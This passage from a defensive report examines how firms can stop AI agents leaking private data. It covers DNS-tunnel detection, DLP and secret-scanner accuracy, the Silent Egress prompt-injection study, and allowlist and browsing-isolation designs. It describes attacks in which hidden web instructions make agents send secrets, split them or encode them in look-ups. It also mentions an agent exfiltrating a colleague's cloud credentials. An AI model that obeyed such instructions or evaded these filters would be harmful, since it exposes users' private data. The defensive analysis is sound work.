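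The procedure uses lossless compression, which shrinks data without losing any of it. A thousand look-ups of the same name at regular intervals compress to almost nothing because a short description can reproduce them, while a thousand different, random-looking names hardly compress at all. If a day's look-ups from one machine to one domain compress to 3 kB, they can have carried at most about 3 kB of hidden information. The calculation includes the names, query types and timing, so it also covers senders who repeat a fixed set of names.

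The firm chooses a threshold, and the system raises an alert whenever the possible leakage exceeds it. Paxson and colleagues say the procedure misses no leak above the threshold. They tested it on 230 billion look-ups from working networks and found 59 confirmed tunnels, which are channels that carry other traffic inside DNS. In company networks where they could distinguish individual machines, a threshold of 4 kB a day gave analysts an average of one or two cases a week to investigate.

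Not all of those cases are attacks, because some legitimate software also sends a lot of information in its look-ups. A lower threshold would catch smaller leaks, but analysts would spend more time checking harmless cases, which is another instance of Lampson's trade-off.

Methods that analyse look-ups afterwards can let a lot of data escape before anyone reacts. *Information Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2024) describes a method that estimates the information sent to each domain as the look-ups arrive. It uses a fixed amount of memory, so a busy resolver can run it continuously. On datasets with more than 250 billion look-ups, it detected leaks as slow as 0.7 bytes a second, with a false-positive rate below 0.004.

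At that speed, a leak would total about 60 kB over a full day, or 15 times the threshold in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two methods measure different things, but it shows how much less sensitive early detection can be.

Neither method would be likely to detect the theft of Nadia's bank figures. An account number and a balance take up a few dozen characters, and even 4 kB is more than a page of plain text. These detectors are useful against malware that stays in contact for days or steals whole files, but much less useful against an agent that needs to send a short secret once.

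### Look-ups only for approved names

The more reliable repair is to stop the agent's programs from making look-ups at all. In a default-deny system, the proxy can do this job, because it resolves a name only after checking it against the approved list. The sandbox then needs three changes:

1. The operator removes the sandbox's resolver settings, so that programs have no server to ask.
2. The firewall blocks DNS traffic from the sandbox, in case a program contacts a resolver of its own choice.
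3. A local file gives programs the proxy's address, so they can find it without a look-up.

The second change is essential because a hostile program can ignore the settings that well-behaved programs follow. Some legitimate programs try to resolve a name before contacting the proxy, and these fail until somebody configures them to leave the look-up to the proxy.

A firm that can't use a proxy can enforce the approved list in its DNS resolver, as Gebala did. This stops look-ups from carrying data to unapproved domains, but the firewall still has to limit connections, because a program that already has an IP address can connect without the resolver.

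The approved list should contain exact host names where possible. If the list allows every name under a domain, a compromised agent can make up names under it that carry data, and the proxy or resolver will look them up. The domain's owner would receive those names, which matters most for domains that many customers share. With exact names, the owner can learn only that somebody looked up an approved name and when. A proxy that saves recent answers reveals even less, because most requests then produce no outside look-up.

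Nadia's price comparison can't work from a fixed list of domain names, but a URL provenance rule can block some leaks through DNS look-ups. The domain name is part of the address, so if the harness checks the whole address before any look-up, it will refuse a name that the agent made up to carry data. The rule can't check look-ups by programs that the agent starts, so an agent that browses freely and handles private data shouldn't also be able to run programs with access to a DNS resolver.

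## Can content inspection recognise the data on its way out?

A domain rule won't stop Nadia's assistant from submitting her bank figures through a Google form. Data loss prevention (DLP) software might, because it checks the figures instead of the destination. But it has to be able to read them and recognise them as private.

### How DLP recognises private data

DLP products usually combine several methods. Microsoft, which sells DLP software, describes a sequence of checks. The software might first search for a pattern, such as eight digits in a row, then run a small calculation to rule out impossible values and look for supporting evidence nearby, such as the word "account". Microsoft's *Classify data using sensitive information types* also describes methods that compare outgoing text with a firm's own records and documents.

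The table applies the main methods to a request that contains only Nadia's account number and balance.

| Method | How it works | Likely result for Nadia's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Searches for chosen words, such as a project's code name | Misses them unless a listed word accompanies the figures |
| Patterns | Searches for text of a certain form | Finds the account number, and many harmless numbers too |
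| Exact data match | Compares text with a database of the firm's sensitive values | Finds the account number, but misses a balance that has changed since the last update |
| Document fingerprints | Searches for text that matches a known document or template | Recognises a whole bank form, but not two figures copied from it |
| Entropy test | Measures how random a string looks | Misses them |
| Trainable classifier | Learns from examples what a type of document looks like | Might recognise a bank letter, but has little to go on here |

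Entropy tests are mainly useful for finding passwords and API keys, which software often generates at random. If *pᵢ* is the share of a string's characters that are character *i*, the string's entropy in bits per character is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

A string that repeats one letter scores zero, while a long random mix of letters and digits scores well above four. An account number uses at most ten different characters, so it can't score more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3, and a filter with a threshold of 4.0 will never flag it.

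All these methods need decrypted content. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* (2023), a review of data breaches, calls encrypted traffic one of the biggest obstacles to content inspection. DLP for agents therefore works best in the harness or in a decrypting proxy. The software must also be able to read the data's format. For example, a text search won't find an account number in a screenshot.

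Some DLP rules rely on sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", that people or software have attached to files. These rules don't need to recognise the content, but a label on a bank statement doesn't follow two figures that the assistant copies into a web address. (Information-flow control tries to solve this problem by carrying the labels along.)

Older detectors designed to search source code also don't cover some of the places where agents handle secrets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, add-ons that teach an agent a task. For example, a skill's written instructions can contain a password, or a program can print one that then enters the model's context.

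### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds.

Suppose the agents at Nadia's firm send 10,000 requests in a week, and 20 of them contain private data that shouldn't leave. The DLP software flags 60 requests, including 15 of those 20:

- Precision = 15 ÷ 60 = 25%
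- Recall = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

If the software blocks everything it flags, it stops 15 leaks, misses five and interrupts 45 legitimate requests. If it only reports what it flags, somebody has to read 60 alerts about requests that have already gone out. The firm can usually raise recall by loosening the rules so that they flag more requests, but precision then tends to fall.

Few independent studies have measured these numbers for complete DLP products. *Scalable Discovery and Continuous Inventory of Personal Data at Rest* (2022) noted that nobody had published a meaningful evaluation of Amazon's or Google's cloud DLP services. The nearest substantial evidence comes from tools that search source code for secrets such as passwords and API keys. These tools use many of the same methods, particularly patterns and entropy tests.

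### What secret detectors find and miss

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 818 public code repositories. An earlier project had searched these repositories with 761 patterns, labelled the results by hand, and found 4,457 different real secrets. The table shows six of the nine tools. Recall here counts a secret as found if the tool reported it anywhere in the right repository.

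| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (vendor anonymous) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% (calculated) | 67% |

The other three tools had precision of 5% or less and recall between 17% and 38%. Gitleaks came closest to doing well on both measures, but more than half of its alerts were wrong. The recall figures are probably somewhat too high, because the benchmark can't include secrets that matched none of the 761 patterns.

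Overly general patterns caused many false alarms. Some tools reported "testpassword" as a password, and TruffleHog mistook part of a web address in GitLab's documentation for an access token. Entropy tests also caused false alarms. The phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scores about 4.1 bits per character, almost the same as a random-looking string Basak and colleagues compared it with.

The tools missed secrets because they had faulty patterns, skipped certain file types or had no rule for a particular kind of key. Results also varied widely by type of secret. TruffleHog found 98% of database and server addresses but only 17% of passwords, while Gitleaks found 41% of the addresses and 85% of the passwords. A firm that ran both tools would find many more secrets than with either alone, but it would also have to deal with both sets of false alarms.

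The same nine tools did worse on a set of 2,114 database secrets. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports that all nine had precision below 50% and recall below 41%. The paper's own tool reached 92% precision and 90% recall, partly by tracing which values a program passes to its database. DLP software that inspects a single outgoing request doesn't have that context.

A newer comparison suggests that scanners find many more secrets when they have rules written for a firm's own data. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 credentials that one organisation's websites had sent to visitors' browsers. TruffleHog was the best of the static scanners, which search for secrets without running or decrypting anything. With six extra rules for the kinds of credential most common in the test, it found 36.6% of the credentials, with a precision of 89.9%. On a subset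 of 129 credentials, the extra rules raised the share it found from 7.0% to 49.6%.

Gorijala's own tool, SecretSifter, found 77.8% of the credentials overall. The paper says that all nine scanners missed 27 of the credentials, or 13.9%. But SecretSifter's results for each type of credential add up to 189 out of 194, so the figures can't all be right. The static scanners' figures are consistent.

Language models can help by judging whether a string that matches a pattern is a secret. *Argus* (2025) describes a system that checks a suspected key's format, the text around it and how the rest of the project uses it. The system reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 54 to 69% for five conventional tools. However, the researchers built the dataset themselves, and judging by the percentages, it probably contained fewer than 100 cases.

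In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a small fine-tuned model scored 0.985 on F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are. Half of the 3,000 test strings were real secrets, which made high precision easier to achieve. If the model's precision and recall were both 98.5% on that test, its precision would fall to about 92% on the Basak benchmark, where about 15% of the candidate strings were real. It would be about 6% if only one string in 1,000 were real, as might happen in ordinary web traffic.

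Credentials are also among the easier kinds of private data to find, since many have a fixed format. DLP would probably do worse on Nadia's correspondence with the bank. It might do better on her account number, because exact data matching can search for that specific number, but none of these studies tested that method.

Speed also matters, because a check on an agent's request must finish before the request goes out. On a sample of 15 repositories, Gitleaks took 46 minutes and ggshield nearly four hours, though a request contains much less data to scan.

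### *Silent Egress* and its four zeros

Four eBay researchers tested simple content filters on an agent in *Silent Egress*, the study of a small open model whose leak rates appeared earlier. The agent had a secret in its context, and the user asked it to summarise a web page with hidden instructions to send that secret to the attacker. The researchers varied which of four parts of the page held the instructions, whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the instructions told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

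The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its reply to the user showed no sign of the leak. DLP that checks only these replies would have missed nearly all of those attacks, so it needs to check the agent's tool calls.

The researchers then tested defences on the simplest attack, in which the agent directly opens a page whose body tells it to send the secret in one piece. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

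| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these prompt defences | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Heuristic filter on web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
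| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |

The four zeros don't establish that content filters work as well as an allowlist. A defence that let through 10% of attacks would still score zero in 30 runs about 4% of the time, and the results have bigger problems than sample size.

The allowlist refused all 30 attempts to send data to an attacker's domain, which was chosen because it was plainly outside the list. This confirms that default deny works when the data goes to an unapproved domain, but it doesn't test leaks through an approved service.

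The heuristic filter blocked numerical addresses, some domain endings and any path containing words such as "exfil" or "collect". The study's example of an attack address contains "collect", so the filter was in effect a small blocklist that included a word the attacker was already using. The attacks didn't adapt to the filter.

The zeros for the keyword and entropy filters are much harder to interpret. Without a defence, the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. With the keyword filter on, it tried in only seven, and the filter blocked all seven. With the entropy filter on, it never tried, so that filter blocked nothing.

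A filter that checks a tool call after the model has written it shouldn't change how often the model tries to leak the secret. The researchers suggest that the agent sometimes reworded the secret to avoid the keywords, but a reworded secret would have passed the filter and counted as a leak. They also suggest that the agent avoided random-looking values while the entropy filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have known about the filter. Some other difference between the runs, or a mistake in counting the attempts, seems more likely, so neither result is good evidence about the filter.

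The made-up API key in the paper's worked example raises further doubts. It contains the words "secret" and "API key", which the keyword filter looks for but real keys rarely contain. Its entropy is about 3.85 bits per character, below the entropy filter's threshold of 4.0, so that filter would have let the key through if the researchers used it in the defence tests. The same filter would have blocked "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which is only ordinary words run together.

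*Silent Egress* also examines whether an attacker can avoid notice by splitting the secret. Splitting lowered Leak@1, the share of runs in which the first request leaked sensitive data, from 0.967 to 0.263. It also made the attack less reliable, as the attacker's server received something in 77% of the runs that split the secret, compared with 99% of those that sent it whole.

The figures for split secrets contain an error, however. Leak@3 is the share of runs in which sensitive data appears somewhere in the first three requests, so every run that counts towards Leak@1 must also count towards Leak@3. But the paper reports a Leak@3 of 0.158, which is lower than its Leak@1. The researchers also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but don't report it, so we don't know how often the attacker could have put the whole secret back together.

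The paper's summary says that splitting gets past simple DLP, but the researchers never ran the split attack against their filters. The claim is plausible, because a filter that looks for a complete key may not recognise a quarter of one.

### The Copilot rule that skipped two folders

DLP can also fail even when it can recognise the data. Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot can write a DLP rule that excludes emails and files with certain sensitivity labels. According to Microsoft, an excluded item may still appear among an answer's sources, but Copilot shouldn't use its contents.

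On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails despite such rules. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a February 3 advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected.

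Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that it had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide and that the flaw hadn't let anyone see information they weren't already authorised to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported that the fix was still incomplete in mid-February and that Microsoft hadn't disclosed how many organisations were affected. Britain's National Health Service had flagged the issue internally.

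The labels were correct, but the protection depended on Copilot applying the rule in every folder, and it didn't. The incident therefore doesn't show how well DLP recognises content. It also wasn't theft, and none of these reports describes data reaching an outsider.

The flaw still matters for exfiltration, because if hostile instructions had compromised Copilot during those weeks, it might have reached confidential emails that the company thought were off limits. Checking that the rule was switched on wouldn't have revealed the flaw, but a firm can look for this kind of gap by putting harmless labelled emails in each folder and asking the assistant about them.

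### Accidents, crude theft and whole sessions

Supporters of DLP can reply that most of these criticisms assume an attacker who tries to hide the data. Agents also share private data by accident, without disguising it.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) tested three commercial models on 20 realistic tasks, with no attacker. Under the default prompt, 81 to 88% of the agents' tool calls contained at least one piece of private data that the task didn't need. The best result came from GPT-4o with an instruction to protect privacy, but more than a third of its calls still contained unnecessary data. Nadia's assistant might, for example, include her account number when it asks a supplier for a quote.

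Not all of this oversharing is a leak, since the recipient may be a trusted service that already has the data, but DLP would still have plenty to catch. ToolMinimize intercepts each tool call after the agent has written it and before the tool runs, which is the right point to catch oversharing. It can remove the unnecessary data from the call, which disrupts the task less than blocking the call.

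Vendors have also extended DLP to what people type into an AI assistant. In Microsoft's example, a firm is planning a confidential merger. If an employee uses the project's code name in a question to Copilot, DLP can block the question and stop Copilot from searching company data or the web for an answer. This check wouldn't help Nadia, because her question contained no private data.

DLP can stop crude theft too, if it checks tool calls. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude Code sent a colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Many cloud credentials have a distinctive format, so pattern matching would have had a good chance of catching them if they left the machine unaltered. A fingerprint of a confidential document could catch an agent that uploads the whole file, but it may not catch a summary, which an agent can write in seconds.

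*Silent Egress* recommends checking several requests together to catch secrets split between them. The software could record what an agent sends during a session and check the combined text at each new request. This works best if the firm has specified which values to protect. A four-digit piece of Nadia's account number would match about one in 10,000 random four-digit numbers, so a single match is weak evidence of a leak. Two different pieces going to the same unfamiliar site within a minute would be much harder to explain as chance.

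The first piece will usually have left before the second reveals the pattern, so the software can block only the rest. It also has to keep copies of outgoing data, which the firm must then protect too. *Silent Egress* didn't test this kind of correlation, so its precision and recall are unknown.

Attackers who know about a DLP system will also look for ways around it. *Researchers reveal data splicing attacks bypassing DLP* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a claim by the security company SquareX that its techniques could exploit browser weaknesses to get files past major DLP products. SquareX has a commercial interest in such findings, but DLP does have to recognise private data in whatever form it leaves, and a compromised agent can change that form before the software inspects it.

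## What an outbound policy for agents should contain

Every control discussed so far, including content inspection, would miss some of the published leaks, so a firm has to combine controls. The right combination depends on what each agent needs to do.

### Which control would have stopped which leak

The table applies seven controls to 12 leaks and flaws from the earlier sections, under these assumptions:

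- The blocklist is the customer's own protective DNS.
- The allowlist checks connections. It is the vendor's list if the product had one, and otherwise a short list of hosts the agent needs.
- The account rule limits an approved service to the firm's own accounts, forms or folders.
- The URL provenance rule covers images as well as pages.
- The DNS restriction lets the agent's tools and programs look up only approved names.
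- DLP inspects decrypted requests, and information-flow control has correct labels.

A question mark means that the published facts don't settle the answer.

| Leak | Blocklist | Allowlist | Account rule | URL provenance rule | DNS restriction | DLP | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLeak, image route | No | ? | No | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| Superhuman | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes |
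| Antigravity | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes |
| Claude Cowork | No | No | Yes | No | No | ? | ? |
| ForcedLeak | ? | No | No | Yes | No | ? | Yes |
| Copilot Cowork | ? | No | No | ? | No | ? | ? |
| Atlassian Rovo | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Claude's choice of links | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | ? |
| Claude Code, download counts | No | No | Yes | ? | No | No | ? |
| Claude Code, DNS look-ups | ? | No | No | No | Yes | ? | ? |
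| ChatGPT and AgentCore, DNS look-ups | No | No | No | No | Yes | ? | ? |

The blocklist column has no "yes". In four of the seven rows marked "no", the data went to a reputable service. In the other three, the request left from the vendor's network, bypassing the customer's resolver. If the vendors had run their own blocklists, those three would become question marks, because the answer would depend on whether the lists included the researchers' domains.

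Allowlists would do better in the table if vendors had removed entries that no task needed. DLP has no "yes" because nobody has published a test of it against these leaks, although it would have had a good chance of recognising Antigravity's cloud credentials.

Two of the question marks for information-flow control show a weakness in how a firm might define a recipient. Claude Cowork sent the file to Anthropic, which a firm using Claude would probably list as a permitted reader. Copilot Cowork sent its message to the user, who was allowed to read all of it. A label check would have to tell Anthropic accounts apart and treat an outside image in a message as a second recipient.

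An account rule, a URL provenance rule and a DNS restriction would together have stopped the leaks in 10 of the table's 11 rows. The exception is Copilot Cowork, where the data left only when the user opened the message. But researchers had looked for gaps in each product's existing defences, so the table doesn't show which controls will stop the most attacks in future.

### Three agents, three policies

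Suppose Nadia's firm runs three agents. Her colleague Omar uses a coding agent to maintain the online shop, Nadia uses her email assistant, and a research agent compares suppliers' prices on the open web.

| | Coding agent | Email assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May reach | Exact hosts of two package registries, and the firm's own code repository | The firm's mail and calendar service | Public web pages, from a cache where possible |
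| Methods | Downloads from the registries; uploads only to the firm's repository | Reading and drafting; sending to approved recipients; no web tool, shell or outside images | Reading only; no forms, log-ins or uploads; a URL provenance rule on every address |
| Who resolves names | The proxy, after checking its list; the sandbox has no DNS | The harness, for the mail service alone | The browsing service or a proxy that uses protective DNS; the agent has no shell |
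| Private data in the run | Source code and test credentials | The mailbox | Only what the question contains |
| Needs human approval | A new host; publishing code or a package | A new recipient; an attachment to an outsider; any change to sharing | Typing anything into a site; a purchase |
| Log | Program, host and outcome of every connection | Every tool call, with its recipients and sources | Every address opened or refused |
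| Main remaining risk | A hostile package; signals sent through the choice of downloads | A bad message that Nadia approves; a trusted recipient's hijacked account | Private details in the question; false information in the answer |

**The coding agent** can work with a short allowlist because Omar knows which sources it needs. NVIDIA, which publishes security tools for agents, recommends enforcing such limits in the operating system so that they cover every program the agent starts.

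A firm can also give each program its own list of allowed destinations. In OpenShell, an open-source sandbox from NVIDIA, a policy could let the installer reach a package registry but block all connections from a script the agent had just written. OpenShell refuses every undeclared connection and logs the destination, the program and the reason. If Omar sees in the log that a new script tried to contact an unknown host, OpenShell has already blocked the leak, and the entry gives him a clue to where the hostile instructions came from.

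Limiting the registries to downloads stops the agent from publishing Omar's code as a package, but a download can still send a signal, as the flaw involving Hugging Face's counters showed. The firm could prevent this by keeping its own copy of the packages it uses, so that the agent never contacts the public registry, but somebody would have to update the copy regularly.

A leak from **the email assistant** would do the most damage, so it gets no general outbound access. If the stranger's invoice contains an instruction to open a web address, the assistant has no tool for that. If the instruction is to email the bank figures, the harness holds the message because the recipient is unknown and shows it to Nadia. The harness must decide when to ask for approval, because a compromised model could decide that approval was unnecessary.

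An agent can send data out through a calendar entry, a shared document or a comment as well as an email, and the danger depends on who can see it. *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI's help page for a restricted version of ChatGPT, ranks connected apps on this basis. It says that reading from a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out than writing to it. OpenAI advises administrators to allow a write action only if they are confident that an attacker can't see its effects. By that test, the assistant could add a private entry to Omar's calendar but couldn't add an entry to a calendar that the firm publishes on its website.

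The policy is inconvenient because Nadia has to open invoice links herself, even when they come from real suppliers. Some official guidance would not give an agent access to her mailbox at all. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Reading correspondence with a bank is plainly not such a task. A firm that accepts the risk against this advice should at least keep the assistant's logs where the assistant can't alter them.

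**The research agent** can read hostile pages freely because it has little data to steal. The main risk is that Nadia will include a secret in her request. "Find the price of 500 steel brackets" reveals almost nothing to a supplier, but "find a supplier we can afford with £4,000 left in the account" gives the agent the account balance, which it could then leak.

The research agent's answer is also untrusted text, because a hostile page could hide instructions for the email assistant in it. The firm can reduce this risk by limiting the answer to a fixed form with a supplier's identifier, a price and a delivery time in days, and using ordinary software to reject anything else. The price could still be false, but a number has little room for instructions.

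### Browsing from a cache

An agent can read web pages without contacting the sites that host them. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, for example, limits browsing to cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), no live requests leave the company's network while the agent browses.

Suppose Nadia's research agent used this mode and read a hostile page with instructions to reveal something by opening one of eight links. The agent might obey, but it would get a stored copy or nothing, and the attacker's server would receive no request. Cached browsing therefore blocks leaks through the agent's choice of page, while URL provenance rules only reduce them. It doesn't stop the hostile page from distorting the agent's answer.

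Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less capable. It turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads for data analysis and network access for the small applications ChatGPT builds. It also limits images, and search results may be out of date or missing, which matters for a price comparison. When OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations, it said the intended users were a small group, such as executives and security teams, and that most people didn't need it.

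Lockdown Mode also leaves some gaps that a firm has to close itself:

- In workspaces that a firm manages, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so an administrator could leave a risky write action available.
- It doesn't affect network access in Codex, so Omar's coding agent would still need its own policy.
- On personal and self-serve business accounts, a user can turn it off for a single chat.

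OpenAI accepts that data could still leak through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. Even so, Willison (2026) wrote that the mode "looks really good to me", although he generally prefers controlling data to controlling destinations. The mode removes the outward channel, one of the three conditions in the lethal trifecta, without requiring anyone to judge which websites are safe.

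### Limiting the sites that one task may touch

An agent that has to book or buy something can't work from cached pages. Google Chrome instead limits which sites the agent may use for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design based on origins. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, which roughly corresponds to one website.

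The design keeps two sets for each session. The agent may read from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on those in the read-writable set. Suppose Nadia asks Chrome's agent to compare three suppliers and fill a basket at a fourth:

1. The planning model proposes the sites it wants to use.
2. A separate gating function decides which are relevant to Nadia's request. It never sees the content of untrusted pages, so a hostile page can't instruct it directly.
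3. Chrome puts the three suppliers in the read-only set and the shop in the read-writable set.
4. If a hostile page tells the agent to type Nadia's details into a form on another site, the gating function has to approve that site before the agent can use it.

Chrome also restricts URLs the model generates to known, public ones, much like OpenAI's crawler check. It asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent is supposed to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

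Unlike a company-wide allowlist, the sets can change with every task, so nobody has to approve the suppliers in advance. But the decision about relevance relies partly on a model, which can make mistakes. Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not yet what it could read.

Soon afterwards, in January and February, Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran independent tests on seven browsers with built-in agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's content, even when both appear on the same page. In several of the products tested, the agent could read across that boundary, so a hostile page that compromised the agent could obtain the other site's data.

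Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated such a theft in ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the preconditions for one, provided the agent followed an attacker's instructions. The failed assumption was that a browser's old boundaries would still hold once an agent could read and act like its user. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt-injection attack, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe no fix. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger separation, but their agents could do less.

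These results are ten months old, and the products may have changed. But the results still give Nadia's firm a good reason to run its research agent in a browser profile that isn't logged in to anything, because an agent with no access to her bank account can't carry data from it to a supplier's website.

### What official guidance says about outbound traffic

Official advice for agents mostly favours allowlists and human approval. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations to limit agents' network access "via a strict allowlist where possible". Any access an agent needs should go through a monitored gateway.

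However, the three US agencies wrote those voluntary practices mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents, although they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document is mainly about agents that exceed their instructions on their own, and the agencies classify actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. An allowlist works the same way whether an agent acts on its own or follows an injected prompt, but the agencies weren't considering office assistants that have to read strangers' email.

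The joint guidance from the six agencies is closer to Nadia's case. It lists network egress among the actions that may need a human checkpoint because mistakes have serious consequences. It also recommends an allowlist of tools, DLP tuned to agents' behaviour, and separate agents for separate functions. It mentions "deny lists" as a kind of guardrail but doesn't specify whether they should contain domains. It doesn't mention protective DNS.

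That omission is striking because the NSA, CISA and Britain's NCSC, which co-wrote the guidance, are three of the strongest supporters of protective DNS. But the guidance also tells organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and the NIST guide to DNS security still recommends protective DNS for networks in general, so the omission isn't a rejection. The agencies seem to treat blocklists as a general network defence, not as an answer to compromised agents.

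OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks goal hijacking first in its list for agentic applications. OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of hidden prompts that turned assistants into "silent exfiltration engines". For the second risk, tool misuse, a summary by the security company Fidelis Security recommends narrow permissions, confirmation before destructive actions and a sandbox with an outbound allowlist. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar advice from AWS and the training organisation SANS, which regard prompt instructions as suggestions and default deny as the real control.

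NIST is still working on more detailed US rules. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the government's standard catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies must now call "Super Intelligence". The project plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, but its page listed no draft of either in October 2026. On November 9, NIST (2026) also published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and their mitigations, with comments open until December 18. NIST intends it to inform later standards, so for now a firm that needs an outbound policy has to work from the broader advice.

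### Where a blocklist still earns its place

A blocklist is most useful for the research agent, because no allowlist can cover the sites it needs. If the agent browses live pages, protective DNS can block some known phishing and malware domains with little overhead. This can prevent some leaks, and also some compromises, because the agent reads fewer hostile pages. A blocklist adds less with cached browsing, because the agent doesn't contact the sites.

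For the coding agent, a blocklist adds almost nothing to an allowlist of three exact hosts. It might block an approved host that someone later reported as malicious, but such a report about a major package registry would more likely be a mistake than evidence of an attack.

The email assistant doesn't need a blocklist for its own traffic either, but Nadia's computer does, because a message from an agent could load an outside image, as in the Copilot Cowork leak. Protective DNS on staff computers blocks these image requests if the domain is already on the list. Blocking outside images in messages from agents would be more reliable because it would also work against unknown domains.

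The firm should also keep the look-up logs for all three, so that it can search them for earlier leaks.

### What the three views still dispute

Supporters of all three views could accept much of this design, but they would still disagree about how often to involve a person. The six agencies' checkpoint for network egress makes sense for an assistant that rarely contacts a new recipient. But if the research agent opens 40 pages per comparison and Nadia runs five comparisons a week, she would have to make 200 approval decisions a week, and she would soon approve pages by habit.

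Supporters of blocklists would ask the user to approve almost nothing, and accept that some bad requests will pass. Supporters of allowlists would ask only about new destinations, and supporters of data-flow controls would ask only when a run combines private data, untrusted content and an outward action. The Flowsh tests suggest that this last approach interrupts people least, but the approver in those tests was simulated. An experiment with real users, some hostile requests and varying numbers of prompts would show whether people decide better when they answer fewer prompts.

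People disagree about giving agents open-web access because they disagree about what agents are for. A strict supporter of allowlists would refuse the research agent live access, or leave that work to people. Someone who prefers blocklists would point out that the firm bought the agent to find suppliers it didn't already know. Separating the research agent from the mailbox partly satisfies both, but it fails when the task needs private data, such as negotiating a price based on the firm's past invoices. It is unclear how many tasks are like that, since the mix of tasks in the Flowsh tests may not match ordinary office work.

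The hardest disagreement is over how much leakage to accept. A national agency can count a cheap control that stops a quarter of thefts as a success, but Nadia's firm has only one bank account, and a single theft could empty it. Lampson's idea of limiting a leak to a few bits is a compromise, but it doesn't protect a secret that fits in one bit, such as whether the firm is about to accept a takeover offer. The only safe policy is to keep such a secret out of any run that can send a signal to a stranger.
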